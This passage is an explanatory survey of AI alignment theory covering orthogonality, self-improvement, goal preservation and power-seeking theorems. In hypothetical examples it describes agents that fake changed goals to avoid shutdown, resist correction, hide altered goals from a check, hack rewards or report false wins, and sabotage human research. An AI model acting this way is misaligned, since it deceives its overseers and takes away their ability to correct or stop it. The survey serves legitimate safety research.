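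In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard is more hopeful that someone can rationally work toward a value they don't yet have. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. The student may need the promise of a good grade or a treat to stay awake, but knows that these are poor reasons for listening to a symphony and dimly sees that there is a better one. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. They stand in for reasons that the student will properly grasp only after coming to love the music.

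Callard resists redescribing the student as already having the goal "get whatever good there is in music". Someone who learns to love music to impress clients is serving an old value, but she argues that a true aspirant takes direction from the value they are trying to acquire. Her account describes people well, and it shows that "already wants it" and "doesn't want it at all" are not the only possibilities. But the aspirant starts with a partial grasp of the value and some responsiveness to it. A machine could be built that way, but greater intelligence alone would not turn a paperclip agent into an aspirant.

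Economists have modelled part of this problem with final goals held fixed. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory of growing awareness, in which an agent discovers acts or results it had not thought of. An agent with two production methods, each of which could yield either paperclips or scrap, has four combinations of results to consider. If it discovers that either method could also yield rustproof paperclips, it has nine. Under their rule, called reverse Bayesianism, the agent moves some probability to the new possibilities but keeps the relative odds of the old ones. For example, if it thought one of the original combinations three times as likely as another, it still thinks so after the discovery.

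In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø let the agent anticipate such discoveries. The agent assigns a probability to meeting a result it can't yet describe, and a utility to whatever that might be. Say an experiment costs 2 and has a 5 per cent chance of replacing a result worth 50 with something unforeseen. The experiment is worthwhile if the agent values the unforeseen result at more than 90. The theory doesn't prescribe this value. It is inferred from the agent's choices, and is lower for an agent that fears the unknown than for one that finds it exciting.

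For a paperclip agent, the figure is a guess about how many paperclips the unforeseen result will bring. In the model, the agent has no reason to let a discovery replace paperclips as its measure of value.

### Whether intelligence includes working out one's goals

So far the paperclip agent has known exactly what it wants, but Petersen thinks no real agent would. A superintelligence trying to make as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether staples count, and whether to count clips in a computer simulation or clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper. Programmers couldn't write down all the answers in advance, so it would have to learn the rest of its final goal.

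Petersen calls the difficulty here Hume's dilemma. If the agent adjusts its final goal for a reason, the adjustment must bring the goal closer to some standard, which then looks like the real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Yet people seem to learn what they ultimately want. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, most readers think his values have changed and he is better for it. One could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to separate from choosing a goal.

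Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. An agent can try to make its beliefs and possible goals fit together while leaving all of them open to revision. A goal needs repair if it both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, or if it requires making them from a material that doesn't exist. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

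Petersen then argues that a superintelligence might become ethical. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves, and software can copy and alter itself so easily that there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor. The agent should therefore see itself as part of a longer thread of purposes, which includes those of the people who built it. Its designers wanted paperclips for holding paper, so it would aim to make useful ones. Because their goals are not sharply separate from other people's either, it would then look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

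The weak point in Petersen's argument is the step from the agent's successors to its designers. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because they will act on them, but this reason doesn't apply to its designers, who have already acted. Knowing why they wanted paperclips doesn't oblige the agent to want the same. "Useful paperclips" and "any bent wire of this shape" can both form part of a coherent set of goals, so the agent can't choose between them on coherence alone. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he exempts from the argument any agent whose goal is simple enough to specify completely, such as making objects of one exact alloy, shape and size.

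His starting point is stronger than his conclusion. An agent with a vague goal has to fill it in, and more intelligence would help it notice the gaps and compare possible ways to fill them. But the agent also needs some tendency to prefer some of these to others, and agents with different tendencies could reason equally well and end up with different goals.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argue that writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control requires general intelligence, the broad kind people have. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the skill with means and ends that Bostrom has in mind. If the two premises use different senses, they can't be combined to show that AI threatens humanity's existence. If they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon think at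 least one of them is false.

Their worry is easiest to see with an agent that at first thinks only about how to bend wire into paperclips. To become dangerous, it has to think about more than wire and notice that people could switch it off, and that it could stop them. An agent able to question so much about its situation could presumably also ask whether paperclips are worth making. It would be odd to call its intelligence general if it could not ask that question.

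A defender of orthogonality can agree that the agent is able to ask whether paperclips are worth making. It might understand every moral argument ever written and predict which ones would persuade a human reader. But the answer depends on the standard the agent applies, and it makes its decisions by how many paperclips will result. By that standard, paperclips are worth making. The off switch, by contrast, affects the number of paperclips, so the agent has a reason to look into it and act on what it learns. On this reply, the same broad notion of intelligence can serve in both premises, because it includes the ability to reflect on goals but not a disposition to abandon a goal that fails someone else's test.

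Neither this reply nor the thesis itself settles which minds engineers will build, although *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong's wording suggests high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motives. People do revise their goals when they reflect, and engineers might build machines that do the same, on purpose or by accident. Because of how its designers or its training had shaped it, such a machine would have a reason to seek intelligence that does not apply to the paperclip agent.

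## Whether an agent can enhance itself and keep its goals

An agent that wants paperclips has reason both to become more intelligent and to keep wanting paperclips, and these two instrumental goals can conflict. New concepts would let it represent goals that it can't represent now, but the process of gaining those concepts might also cause it to adopt one of those goals. By its present standard that would be a disaster, and a worse one if the new version were more capable. Omohundro expected a careful agent to manage this risk by studying itself before it changed anything. According to a more recent argument, the risk would deter most agents from enhancing themselves at all, at least for a time.

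### Why an AI might fear its successor

Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the usual reasons for people to fear a machine more capable than themselves apply just as well when the machine's maker is an AI. The machine's goals could be almost anything, it would probably seek resources and resist attempts to stop it, and nobody knows how to make sure that its goals match its maker's. For example, the paperclip agent might build a stronger system to collect the world's steel, and that system might start taking apart the hardware the agent runs on, then destroy the agent when it tries to interfere.

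An agent can give its successor the same goal as a precaution and still end up in conflict with it. If the first agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible *itself*, a successor with a copy of that goal will want to make them itself too, and the two will compete for wire. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training has to reward a system for what it does, not for paperclips that somebody else made. For the same reason, he doubts that an agent could safely enhance itself by running millions of copies.

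Another obstacle comes from how engineers train current AI systems. They score a system's behaviour and adjust the system until it scores well, but it may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied high scores during training. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests in a virtual world with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half were useless. Similarly, a system that earned its scores by bending wire into paperclips might come to care about bending wire rather than making paperclips. If it trained a successor by the same scoring rule, the successor might discover that casting paperclips in moulds scored better, and come to care about casting. The factory would make more paperclips, but the first system would see the successor as a failure and a rival for metal.

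An agent that retrains itself risks handing its resources to something with other goals, just as it would if it built a separate machine. It couldn't simply copy its goals over, because training spreads learned goals across billions of numbers that no one, including the agent, can yet read reliably. The argument is much weaker for an agent whose goal is an explicit piece of code that it can find and copy, provided that a goal of making paperclips, for example, covers everyone's paperclips and not only the agent's own.

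### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an AI would act on this fear depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version (making sure it shares the present version's goals). The abilities could appear in any of six orders.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's first rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
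| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib's danger ratings are not entirely consistent. An AI that can align a successor before it can build one will start improving as soon as it is able, whether or not it saw the risk first. Yet Salib rates the danger low if the AI saw the risk first and high if it didn't. The inconsistency matters little, because Salib thinks one order is far more likely than the others: seeing the risk, then improving, then aligning.

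To see the risk in improving itself, an AI only needs to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Deliberately improving itself also requires expertise in machine learning. Alignment should be harder still, since most ways of building a more capable system would give it the wrong goals. Human abilities show the same pattern. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can build better AI, and none has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easy, AI could improve itself freely, but Salib thinks people would probably solve alignment first.

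When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not, in his judgement, very good at machine learning research. By October 2026, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) described a common arrangement in which an AI agent proposes changes to its own code, prompts or model and an automatic check accepts or rejects them. This fits Salib's view that the ability to improve AI would arrive before the ability to align it. But it is poor evidence about what an AI would choose, because designers set up the arrangement and the agent never had to decide whether to take part.

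### When the gamble pays

An agent has to weigh the risk to its goal against the gain from enhancement. Suppose the paperclip agent has a 0.4 chance of achieving its goal as it is. An enhanced version would have a 0.9 chance if the goal survived the enhancement and no chance if it didn't. If *s* is the probability that the goal survives, enhancement is worthwhile when

$$0.9\,s>0.4$$

so *s* must be more than about 44 per cent. Now suppose that rivals are improving too, and that standing still would cut the agent's own chance from 0.4 to 0.1. If the enhanced version could still expect 0.9, a survival probability of just over 11 per cent would be enough. The agent could then have good reason to accept an enhancement that would probably destroy its goal.

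These thresholds depend on what happens if the agent loses its goal. A version with changed goals might keep the factory running for other reasons, giving the original goal a 0.2 chance of being achieved anyway. The 44 per cent threshold would then fall to 29 per cent.

Small risks also add up. If the agent can reach 0.9 only through a series of changes, and its goal has an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, a series of 15 changes is worth making but a series of 16 is not. An agent that checked each change separately against the 44 per cent threshold would approve all 16 and end up worse off than if it had stayed as it was.

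The agent can also wait. Suppose its goal has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an enhancement today, and the enhanced version would have a 0.9 chance of achieving that goal if it survived. Enhancing now then gives a 0.45 chance of success. A year's research on alignment would raise the goal's chance of survival to 90 per cent, but the delay would lower the enhanced version's chance of success to 0.8. Waiting then gives 0.72, which is better than enhancing now or never enhancing. Salib's argument works best as a case for this sort of delay. But if rivals would use the year to cut the enhanced version's chance to 0.45, waiting would give only 0.405, and the agent should enhance itself immediately.

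Salib suggests that AIs could avoid such races more easily than people can. They might show one another their code, or predict the behaviour of a rival that is an exact copy. Agreement would also be easier because few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first. These AIs might even sabotage human research to stop people from building stronger systems. Salib accepts that the agreement could break down if people kept adding new AIs.

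### Safer improvements and less careful agents

Many improvements pose little threat to an agent's goal. The paperclip agent could buy faster processors, learn more about metals or train narrow programs to use as tools. Suppose new hardware would raise its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 if its goal survived, and the goal was 99 per cent likely to survive. The overall chance would be 0.594. If a complete redesign would raise the chance of success to 0.9 but the goal was only 60 per cent likely to survive, the overall chance would be 0.54. The agent should choose the hardware first. It might then use its extra capacity to work out how to make the redesign safe.

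Salib grants that better hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but adds that building it might require a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. He also thinks a mind running at enormous speed would face such different problems and opportunities that its priorities might shift. This seems unlikely to be a problem for an agent whose final goal is fixed, because speed would only change which plans best served that goal. It is a more serious concern for an agent whose goals keep developing as it learns.

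An agent could also test each change on a copy and keep a backup. This helps only if the agent can tell whether the copy's goals have changed. A copy with different goals would have a reason to hide them, and once in control it would not want anyone to restore the old version.

Some goals are easier to pass on to a successor than others. An agent that wants to make as many objects of one exact shape as possible might be able to check that its successor wants the same. An agent that cares about human welfare in detail would have much more to check. If so, caution would hold back agents with complicated, humane goals more than single-minded ones. This difference would also weaken Salib's reassurance about easy alignment, because an AI might easily align a successor with a simple goal while people still struggled to align an AI with theirs. But a goal that is simple to state may still be hard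 to locate inside a trained system, so the advantage would be greatest for agents with explicitly written goals.

The first agent to improve itself may be a careless one. With enough computing power, a program could try out changes to itself and keep whichever raised its score, without any idea that its goals were at risk. Salib reasonably considers such accidental progress less reliable than deliberate research, but it could still let an agent improve itself before it can recognize the danger. Recognizing the danger doesn't guarantee caution either, and Salib notes that people continue to develop AI rapidly despite understanding the risks.

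### Goals stated in outdated concepts

An agent that copies its goal perfectly into a new version of itself may still fail to preserve it if the new version describes the world differently. The goal refers to things in the agent's ontology, its account of what exists, and learning can replace that ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, and its new description of the world may not mention them at all. It still has the old goal in memory but can't tell which states of the world would satisfy it.

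De Blanc proposes translating each new state into the old ontology and valuing it by its translation. If *φ(o|s)* is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *o*, then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To find *φ*, a program searches for two translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

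He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation the program found in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and each square next to an end with its old counterpart. It split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The right end is therefore still worth 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect.

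The goal would have been harder to translate if the agent had wanted to stand on the third square from the left. In the old corridor, this was also the square next to the right end, so the agent never had to decide which of the two it meant. In a corridor of five squares, they are different squares. De Blanc's translation makes the square next to the right end worth 1 and the third from the left worth about 0.5. These values come from comparing the structure of the two models, and nothing in the agent's original goal shows whether they are right.

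De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. A designer could avoid needing such a method by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory data, which stays the same when the agent adopts a new theory. But the agent might then achieve its goal by tampering with its sensors.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor finds the known solutions unsatisfactory and uses ontological change as one of several arguments for what she calls the obliqueness thesis. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. Paperclips, for example, seem natural to care about for a mind near the human level, but might be an awkward category for a mind that thinks in terms of much deeper physics. The thesis rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality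 thesis and the opposite view, that all agents' final goals converge as the agents grow more intelligent.

Taylor also doubts that an agent's values are a separate part of it that reasoning doesn't change. Suppose an agent values a lottery ticket at half a paperclip. It might think the ticket has an even chance of winning something worth one paperclip, or a quarter chance of winning something worth two. It would make the same choice either way, so an observer can't separate its beliefs from its values by looking at that choice. Taylor considers this argument relatively weak and gives another based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and different versions of the method can settle on different probabilities for them, much as different agents can have different goals.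 But further reasoning revises these probabilities as they settle, just as it revises ordinary beliefs.

These arguments are about what tends to happen, so they don't rule out a highly intelligent agent that wants paperclips. Such an agent could use its new ontology to predict events and its old one to judge them, translating between the two. But the corridor example shows that an old goal may not determine the translation, so the agent can't be sure its enhanced self would choose the translation it would have wanted.

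Greater capacity can also weaken the effect of the instruction an agent has received. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if an agent modifies itself to represent many more hypotheses, a limited number of corrections may no longer generalise to new cases. Given twenty examples of acceptable paperclips, a simple learner might be left with one rule that fits them all, while a more flexible learner might find thousands, many of which give conflicting answers about whether a twenty-first paperclip is acceptable.

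### Which agents would keep their goals

An agent can want to preserve its goals only if it evaluates changes in the right way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that at every step both acts on the world and chooses its next utility function. One example is a chess program that earns rewards for winning and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

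Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it expects to earn 0.6 per step by playing chess and values each step nine-tenths as much as the one before. Suppose also that it would stop winning games if it had the new utility function. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value the two options as follows.

| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Assumes that future choices follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug |
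|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present plan | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present plan | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its modified self's plan | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise that its modified self will play differently, so it could ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent sees that if it changed its goal, it would win nothing after the current step, so it leaves the goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by its original goal, whatever happens along the way. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, while the newer result also covers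 agents that break ties arbitrarily.

This shows that Omohundro's reasoning holds for realistic agents, though that doesn't always benefit their designers. An agent given the wrong goal will resist correction, and one meant to learn better goals over time may change itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program hacking the game to report wins that never happened, since it could do that without changing its goal.

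But the proof assumes an agent that knows what each modification would do to it and already acts as well as possible. Such an agent has little to gain from more intelligence. The limits that give a bounded agent a reason to enhance itself also make it hard to foresee what enhancement will do. So the theorem shows that a realistic agent would want to keep its goals, but not that a bounded one could. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the formal results as conditional. It cites evidence that alignment can shift over a short series of updates to real systems, and reports that the effects of a longer series are not yet known.

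### Trusting a stronger reasoner

An agent that creates a more intelligent successor has to trust it without knowing exactly what it will do, because an agent that could predict the successor's every move would already be as good at choosing moves. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the AI researcher Abram Demski calls self-trust the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modification.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, ask when an agent would approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals, which would approve another in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The natural approach is for the agent to take an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms *T* that the action is safe. If it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, it doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, so it has to prove in *T* that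 any action *T* proves safe really is safe.

An agent cannot usefully prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* can already prove *X*. Let *X* be the statement that melting down the factory is safe. An agent that could prove its own proofs trustworthy in every case could then prove that melting down the factory is safe. It could prove the same of any other action, so its proofs would be worthless.

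The agent can avoid this by building a successor that uses weaker axioms, because a strong enough set of axioms can prove a weaker set trustworthy. But that successor could approve only a successor with even weaker axioms. Each generation would accept a narrower range of proofs than the one before, which conflicts with the aim of becoming more intelligent.

The difficulty may come more from formal proof than from self-improvement, since real agents act mostly on probabilities. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* has lost interest in the Löb's theorem approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have proved one such result, set out in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. They show that an agent that uses its original beliefs to choose its responses to all possible observations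 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and that self-modification matters only through the actions that follow.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces perfect logical knowledge with learning, and argues that under certain conditions the agent's average error shrinks towards zero. A small average error may not be enough to preserve the agent's goals. One mistake in a million decisions hardly affects the average, but if that mistake replaces the agent's final goal, every later decision will serve the wrong goal.

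If the agent relies on a test instead of a proof, the test can't be right in every case. Moser and colleagues consider a check that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new program. A program counts as good if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and the present program outputs 0. They construct a replacement that runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check therefore either accepts a program no better than the present one or rejects a real improvement. The same problem arises for a check that uses random numbers, if it has to be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case.

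An agent may be able to enhance itself safely by rejecting any doubtful change, but it will miss some improvements. It can also test a fixed number of proposals for a fixed time and choose one that scores better than the present version. Moser and colleagues prove that this works for the score within the time limit, but that each update in a series can raise that score while lowering the true one. For example, a paperclip agent that tests updates for an hour might start with machines that make 100 paperclips an hour and last 1,000 hours. One update makes them produce 110 an hour but wear out after 800 hours, and the next makes them produce 121 an hour but wear out after 640. Hourly output rises by 10 per cent each time, while lifetime output falls from 100,000 paperclips to 88,000 and then to 77,440.

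### Changing a goal on purpose

An agent can sometimes serve a goal best by giving it up. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical villain who has a gun and a scanner that can read goals. The villain threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change what you want. Changing only your behavior wouldn't work, because the scanner would show that your goal was the same.

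A rational agent should change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its present goal better. Miller and colleagues think this will usually also require that the agent care how others treat it and that they be able to observe at least part of its goal. Omohundro had already described an agent that adds a desire for revenge so that opponents will believe its threats. An agent could also give itself an enormous aversion to yielding to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to blackmail it.

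In their main story, programmers are afraid of a paperclip agent and may switch it off. The agent would make a million paperclips if they left it running, but with its present goal there is only a 10 per cent chance that they will, so it can expect 100,000 on average. If it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to the programmers' wishes, they will leave it running, and it will make half a million. It could also pretend to change, in which case it would make a million if the programmers believed it and none if they caught it. Pretending is better than rewriting its goal only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

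A more intelligent agent might lie well enough to keep its original goal, while a less intelligent one might keep its goal because it never thinks of changing it. The final goal an agent ends up with can therefore depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues see this as a counterexample to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal in *every* environment. (Yudkowsky's strong form is a different claim.) They accept the weaker thesis that almost any combination is possible in *some* environment. An agent far more powerful than everyone else can keep its goal because it doesn't need to please anybody. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably change its goal somewhat, and one in extreme competition with its equals might give up almost all of its original goal.

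This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes next can't depend on how it has modified itself, so their model leaves out programmers who inspect its goals and villains with scanners. In both cases the agent judges each change by the goal it has at the time, but once it has changed, it judges by the new goal. After the agent in the story comes to care about people, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to turn it back into a pure paperclip maker, and it uses considerable computing power to look for it.

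## Whether the drive follows for most possible goals

What is true of the paperclip agent may not be true of agents with other goals. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with most goals would seek the same means, and others have tried to show that the proofs do not establish this. They are sometimes arguing about different claims, because "most agents would want more intelligence" can mean that becoming more intelligent is useful for most goals, that it is the best available act for most goals, or that real agents will pursue it.

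Suppose 100 agents with different goals each have a free month that they could spend on a metallurgy course. The course might be useful to 90 of them but the best use of the month for only 40, because the others have something more urgent to do. Perhaps only 20 will enrol, because the rest haven't heard of the course or don't realise how much it would help. An argument that the course is useful to most of the agents therefore doesn't show that it is the best use of the month for most of them, let alone that most will enrol.

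### A model of gathering resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. On each turn, the agent takes an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and some produce them. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, including energy, matter and technology. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the strategy that gives the highest total score.

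Their main theorem is about a region the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can get more resources from the region than it uses to extract them, as with solar panels that eventually yield more energy than it took to build them. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy involves taking some. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss there. For example, a paperclip-making agent that valued an untouched forest as much as 50 paperclips would still exploit the forest if that yielded 51.

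In their toy example, the universe consists of bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in certain regions. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. If it has only a region of four 0s, the best it can do is burn two and flip the other two. If it also has a region of four bits that it doesn't care about, it can burn those and flip all four 0s to 1s.

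Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Extra resources can't hurt an agent in their model, since it can leave them unused and needs no time to think about them. The theorems are still useful because they state the conditions exactly: the agent must gain more resources than it spends getting them, and it must have a use for them.

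The model can include computing power, but only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing it with a universe in which the agent's actions normally have an effect once every hundred turns, and more often if it acquires a certain resource. Over 1,000 turns, the agent would normally act 10 times. If it used the first two actions to get the resource and could then act every ten turns, it would have 80 actions left for its goal. By the theorem, it should get the resource if 80 actions would serve its goal better than 10.

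But the resource makes this agent faster without improving its judgement, because it already chose each action perfectly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model treats the agent as more or less omniscient. They suggest that a model of bounded agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power or becoming more rational, that "may only apply to bounded rational agents". Their theorems therefore give much stronger support to a drive to gather resources than to a drive to become more intelligent.

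### POWER and a small decision tree

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how many goals favour keeping options open. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and its goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The optimal policy earns the most total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 for every step into the future.

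They define the POWER of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged across many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\*_R(s)* is the total reward that the best policy for goal *R* earns starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

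The paper's main example is a small tree with three branches. One branch is a single state that the agent can never leave. The left branch has one state where the agent can stay and another that it can visit only every other step. The right branch has two states, and the agent can stay in either. Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters.

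| Branch | What the agent can do in the long run | POWER | Share of goals for which the branch is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay in one state | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | 0.58 | 29% |
| Right | Stay in either of two states | 0.67 | 47% |

In the dead end, the agent gets the one reward available there, which averages 0.5. If it goes right, it can settle in the better of two states, where the reward averages 0.67. Going right is the best choice for more goals than either alternative, though still for fewer than half. When only two branches are compared, going right is better than the dead end for 67 per cent of goals and better than going left for 60 per cent.

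The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger, then for most goals a patient optimal agent does at least as well in the larger set. "Most" here means that if Turner and colleagues shuffle a reward function, so that the same rewards go to different states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is a much weaker standard than the 90 per cent that Arbital suggests for convergence. It also counts every shuffle equally, although Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

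One consequence is that patient optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down, because an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other outcome. But seeking POWER isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which an agent can step to a state with a POWER of 0.75 or one with 0.67, and the lower-POWER state is the better choice for two-thirds of goals. For those goals, the higher-POWER state is a detour. Similarly, a traveller can reach more places from a major airport than from a village bus stop, but going to the airport would waste time if they only wanted to reach the next village.

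POWER also changes little when the agent can easily reverse a step. If it can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − *γ*, or 0.01 when *γ* is 0.99. A patient agent that could install or remove a planning module at any time would therefore have almost the same POWER with or without it. The theorems matter most when an agent might permanently lose an option, and many opportunities for self-enhancement don't carry that risk.

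### Why a perfect chooser has no use for better thinking

The main results of Turner and colleagues have the same limitation as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because they are about agents that already follow the best policy for their goals. Such an agent can't improve its choices by thinking more, so further computation has no value to it. The theorems can show that it would often want to survive or keep its options open, but not that it would want to be more intelligent.

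In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider agents that don't know the best policy. They point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Their example is an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. If it goes left, half of its actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, nearly all of its actions lead to a single outcome, and only one action leads to each of two other outcomes.

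If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has more POWER on the right, because it can choose the best of three outcomes (an average reward of 0.75) instead of the best of two (0.67). An agent that would never find the two rare actions has more POWER on the left, because on the right it can only get the common outcome (0.5). Limits on an agent's thinking therefore change which direction gives it more POWER.

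To allow for this, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy in their definition with the best policy the agent knows about. At the start of the example, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 0.5. This rises to 0.75 once it has learned everything except the two rare actions, and to 0.83 when it knows those too. The world stays the same, so the whole gain comes from the agent's knowledge.

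This supports the claim that better thinking is useful for a wide range of goals. It doesn't show that better thinking is the best thing to pursue, because the agent's learning takes place outside the model. The agent has no "improve my policy" action to compare with going left or right, and improving takes nothing away from its other pursuits.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to agents whose policies fall short of optimal by at most a small amount. But better thinking could improve such an agent's performance by no more than that amount, and the agents with the most to gain from enhancement are those furthest from optimal.

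### Agents that choose in other ways

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses well. It requires only that the agent's way of deciding be retargetable. Roughly, this means that if the agent chooses from a small set of outcomes with one goal, a suitable change of goal would make it choose from a larger set instead.

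They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and each represents a different goal.

| How the agent chooses | Goals that favour survival | Goals that favour death | Goals that favour neither |
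|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random, with better outcomes more likely | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The same tendency appears in an agent that looks at a few outcomes at random and takes the best, as an agent with limited time and computing power might. The tendency gets stronger as the larger set of outcomes grows. If survival offers 500 times as many outcomes of the same kind as death does, at least 500 times as many goals favour survival as favour death.

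This extension closes part of the gap by showing that agents can tend towards larger sets of outcomes without choosing optimally. If an agent chooses among outcomes in one of these ways, and an upgrade would let it reach many outcomes that it otherwise couldn't, it will favour the upgrade under most goals. This could apply, for example, to a paperclip agent that needs a better navigation program to reach the asteroid belt.

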